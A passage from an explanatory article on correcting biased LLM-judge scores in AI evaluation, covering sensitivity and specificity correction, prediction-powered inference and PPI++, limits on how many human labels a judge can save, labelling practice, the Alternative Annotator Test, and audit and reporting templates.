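Here p is the observed rate over n judged answers, t is the corrected rate, q₁ is the judge's sensitivity and q₀ is its specificity. People have labelled m₁ answers as correct and m₀ as wrong to estimate q₁ and q₀. Judging more answers shrinks only the first term.

For system B, with 1,000 judged answers and 100 human labels of each kind, the 95% margin of error is about ten points either way. Even with unlimited judged answers, it would be about nine. If people instead labelled 200 of B's answers and the evaluator counted the correct ones, the margin would be about seven points. With this judge, the corrected estimate is therefore less precise than one based on human labels alone.

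Lee and colleagues derive when the correction helps. If a judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both have to be above about 85%. At 85%, the correction helps only for systems that are right about half the time. At 90%, it helps for systems that are truly right between roughly 17% and 83% of the time. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena votes was accurate enough for the correction to help, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier task.

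In simulations with 1,000 test answers, 200 labels and the same judge as above, the 95% intervals contained the true rate about 95% of the time at every level of accuracy. Intervals around the raw score almost never contained it, except near the accuracy at which the judge's two kinds of error cancel out.

For the second test, they estimated the win rates of six chatbots from Chatbot Arena with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. They used 10% of the human votes to estimate the judge's error rates and the rest to check the results, and repeated this with 100 random splits. The correction brought the average bias close to zero. The intervals contained the true win rate 95% to 99% of the time, but they were 18 to 27 points wide, too wide to separate closely matched chatbots.

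The paper's guide to how many labels to collect is easy to misread. In one example, about 200 labels give an interval less than ten points wide, but the judge there accepts 30% of answers and has a specificity of 0.70, so the corrected score is zero. For a system that is right half the time, the same formula gives about 640 labels.

### Prediction-powered inference

The correction above uses human labels only to learn about the judge. If people labelled a random sample of the system's answers, those labels also show directly how often the system is right. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses both kinds of information:

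1. The judge grades 10,000 of the system's answers and accepts 60.0%.
2. People label another 200 answers, drawn at random from the same system, and mark 52.0% correct.
3. The judge grades those 200 answers too and accepts 61.5%, so the human-minus-judge difference averages −9.5 points.
4. Adding the difference to the judge's score on the large set gives 60.0 − 9.5 = 50.5%.

As a formula,

estimate = average judge score on the large set + average of (human − judge) on the labelled set

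The estimate is lower than the 52.0% from human labels alone because the judge accepted a slightly higher share of the 200 answers than of the 10,000. This suggests that the labelled sample happened to contain a higher share of correct answers. A badly biased judge can still be useful for this, because a constant bias affects both sets equally and cancels out.

A noisy judge can add more error than it removes, so a refined version called PPI++ gives the judge's evidence a weight, λ:

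estimate = human average + λ × (judge average on the large set − judge average on the labelled set)

With λ = 1 this is the original method, and with λ = 0 it ignores the judge. PPI++ chooses λ to minimise the variance, so with enough data it should do at least as well as human labels alone. These are the margins for system B, with 200 labels and so many judged answers that their sampling error is negligible:

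| Method | 95% margin of error (points) |
|---|---|
| Sensitivity and specificity correction | ±8.9 |
| Human labels alone | ±6.9 |
| Prediction-powered inference (λ = 1) | ±6.0 |
| PPI++ (λ = 0.625) | ±5.5 |

Prediction-powered inference assumes that the labelled answers are typical of the answers the judge scores. Suppose people labelled an older batch in which 75% of answers were correct. At that rate this judge's errors cancel, so the average difference between its scores and the human labels is zero, and the method leaves B's 60% uncorrected. The sensitivity and specificity correction would still give 50% if the judge's error rates hadn't changed, which is why Lee and colleagues prefer it.

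### One judge, different error rates

Whether the error rates do stay the same from one system to the next is a question for data, and Fiedler checked it on MMLU-Pro. Two judges compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B. In biology, Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's. These are its estimates of Gemma's lead in biology:

| Method | Estimated lead (points) | 95% interval |
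|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | |
| Raw judge scores | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Correction with shared error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Correction with separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++ with separate labels | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The raw scores ranked the wrong model higher, and the shared correction more than doubled the error. Using separate error rates made the interval too wide to be useful. Only PPI++ put the right model ahead, but it overstated the lead by ten points. When J is this low, PPI++ relies mostly on the labelled sample, so the overstatement may come from an unrepresentative sample. The second judge, Gemma 4 31B, produced the same pattern.

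In mathematics, J was between 0.40 and 0.67 and did not differ significantly between the two models for either judge. The shared correction with Mistral Large still gave Qwen a statistically significant lead of 8.9 points, when the models were actually 0.3 points apart. PPI++ estimated the gap at 0.9 points, with an interval that included zero. Sharing error rates can therefore be unsafe even when J is similar for both systems, particularly when the systems are nearly tied.

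An evaluator comparing two systems should collect human labels for answers from both, and collect new labels when the task changes. This doubles the labeling work that using a judge was meant to reduce.

### How many labels a judge can save

Dorner and colleagues prove that if the judge is no more accurate than the system it evaluates, no unbiased correction can cut the number of human labels needed by more than half, however many answers the judge grades.

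If a system gets 90 of 100 answers right and a judge's verdicts are also right on 90 of them, the judge might, in a favourable case, catch all ten mistakes and wrongly reject ten correct answers. Only half of its 20 rejections would be justified, and finding that share takes human labels, not more judge verdicts. Combined with judge verdicts on many more answers, 100 human labels would then estimate the system's accuracy as precisely as 180 labels alone. If the judge's ten errors were all wrongful acceptances instead, it would accept every answer, and its verdicts would add no precision to the 100 labels.

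In general, a judge can multiply the value of each label by at most

1 / (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human ones. Dorner and colleagues show that ρ² can't exceed one half when the judge agrees with people at least half the time but no more often than the system is right. They also show that PPI++ with the best λ is already optimal in this setting, so a cleverer formula won't get around the limit.

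Measured savings were usually smaller. On MMLU, with GPT-4, Claude Sonnet and Llama 3 70B as judges, the multiplier was below two, often well below, except when they graded the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, with GPT-4 as the judge, it came close to two for some models but never reached it. Using the judge's probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts raised the multiplier, but not above two for a system stronger than the judge. The limit doesn't apply to the judge in the running example, because that judge is more accurate than system B (80% against 50%), but it still only makes 200 labels as useful as 320.

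The limit is higher when judging is easier than answering. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the system it grades, the maximum multiplier is four. A judge with a good reference answer may well meet this condition, and so may a strong model that grades a small, cheap one. The condition is hard to meet when a new frontier model is graded without references, which is also when expert labels cost the most.

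### Collecting the labels

The labelled answers should be a random sample of the answers that the evaluation covers. If a system is right 95% of the time, though, 200 labels will include only about ten mistakes, far too few to estimate the judge's specificity. Labelling more random answers is safer than looking for more mistakes among the answers that the judge rejected, because that leaves out the mistakes the judge accepted and so makes its specificity look too high.

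People should also label before they see the judge's verdict. *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* warns that people shown a machine's answer first tend to agree with it even when it is wrong, and cites an experiment on this by Agudo and colleagues (2024). *Build an expert judge*, a guide from Chrome for Developers, instead recommends saving time by having an LLM write the first labels and experts check and fix them.

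Suppose people check the judge's verdicts on 200 of system B's answers. The judge wrongly accepted 30 of them, and the checkers miss half of these errors. The labels then show 115 correct answers instead of the true 100, and the judge's specificity appears to be 0.82 when it is really 0.70. As a result, the correction gives B a score of 57.5% instead of 50%. Checking an LLM's labels may be good enough for drafting a rubric, but not for measuring a judge's errors.

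Labelling blind is difficult because grading long answers against a complex rubric is slow and people interpret the rubric differently. *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* proposes that experts instead list the facts a good answer should contain, and that an LLM then check each answer for them. Chrome for Developers suggests having a second expert label a small subset, and revising the rubric before continuing if the two experts disagree.

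The evaluator should keep every person's label, not just the majority verdict, since some items have no single right answer. The judge should also get the same instructions as the people. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) looked at how studies used SummEval, a set of human ratings of news summaries. The original raters compared five summaries at a time and scored fluency from 1 to 5. Later studies had judges use scales such as 1 to 3 or 1 to 100, and some changed or omitted the definition of fluency. A low correlation with the human ratings in such a study could be due to a poor judge or to the difference in instructions.

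### Testing whether a judge can replace a person

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a way to test whether an LLM judge's individual verdicts are good enough to use in place of a person's. Correcting the judge's average score doesn't show this. The test needs at least three human annotators and 50 to 100 items.

The test leaves out one person at a time and compares how well that person and the judge agree with the remaining people. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara label 100 items, and the evaluator leaves out Ann. The judge matches Ben and Cara better than Ann does on 12 items, Ann matches them better on 15, and the other 73 are ties. Counting ties for both, the judge does at least as well as Ann on 85% of items, and Ann does at least as well as the judge on 88%.

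Because a judge is cheaper than a person, the test allows it to be worse by a small margin, ε. The judge beats Ann if its 85% is significantly higher than 88% minus ε. The evaluator repeats this for Ben and Cara, adjusts for running several tests, and accepts the judge if it beats at least half of the people.

In this example, the judge fails to beat Ann if ε is 0.1 but beats her easily if ε is 0.2, so the evaluator should choose ε before seeing the results and report it.

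Calderon and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets. Closed models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 did best, passing on eight of the ten. Adding examples to the prompt helped on most datasets, while step-by-step reasoning and combining models did not bring similar gains.

They say that researchers can confidently rely on a model that passes, but this goes too far when the model is used to score systems. The test compares the judge with the people available, so careless annotators make it easier to pass. It also doesn't check whether the judge's mistakes lean in one direction. A judge could pass and still inflate every score, or favour one system, so its average scores would need correcting.

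### Audits and reporting

Few studies check their judges at all, but the exact share is unclear. In *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, Yang and colleagues report the 16% for 2025 mentioned earlier, but also a figure of fewer than 8% of papers. The lower figure probably covers all text-generation papers since 2020, including those from years when hardly anyone used a judge. If so, it is not the share of studies with a judge that validate it. If the 16% is also a share of all papers, about a third of the 2025 papers that used a judge checked it against people, since 46% used one. LLMs extracted these data from the papers, so the percentages contain some error.

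In October 2026, Google published advice on auditing LLM judges. *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes three parts: scoring the same output several times to check stability, measuring agreement with experts using a statistic that corrects for chance, and using several judges. Using several judges includes giving each one a single criterion, so that neat formatting doesn't raise the score for accuracy, and comparing at least two models on the same output.

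Only the second part can reveal an error that the judges share. But a chance-corrected statistic such as kappa combines false positives and false negatives in one number, so an auditor should also report sensitivity and specificity.

Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues (2026), in *LLJ Cards*, offer a more detailed template, with 45 questions on five cards:

| Card | What the evaluator records |
|---|---|
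| Context | The task, the source of the data, the audience and the known risks |
| Evaluation criteria | What the evaluation measures, how the evaluator chose the criteria and what they miss |
| Prototyping | The models and prompts tried, the pilot data and when to stop refining |
| Pipeline | The final model, version, access date, settings, prompt and scoring method |
| Evaluation | How the evaluator checked the judge, its limitations and the harm that wrong results could do |

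They recommend a pilot with both randomly chosen and deliberately difficult cases. The difficult cases help find faults, but the evaluator should leave them out when estimating error rates, because they would make the judge look worse than it is on ordinary answers. They also ask evaluators to revalidate a judge in each new setting instead of relying on earlier studies. The paper illustrates the cards with examples from summarisation, safety training and data labelling, but doesn't test whether filling them in improves evaluations.

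Fiedler's checklist is shorter and more statistical. A report should say whether the scores are raw or corrected, how many human labels the correction used, and whether the labelled outputs came from each system or only one. It should give the judge's sensitivity, specificity and J with confidence intervals, and for a comparison, the difference in J between the systems. It should also say which sources of uncertainty the intervals cover, because an interval based only on the number of test questions leaves out the uncertainty in the judge's error rates. If J is low or differs greatly between the systems, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim rather than trying other corrections until one gives a convenient answer.
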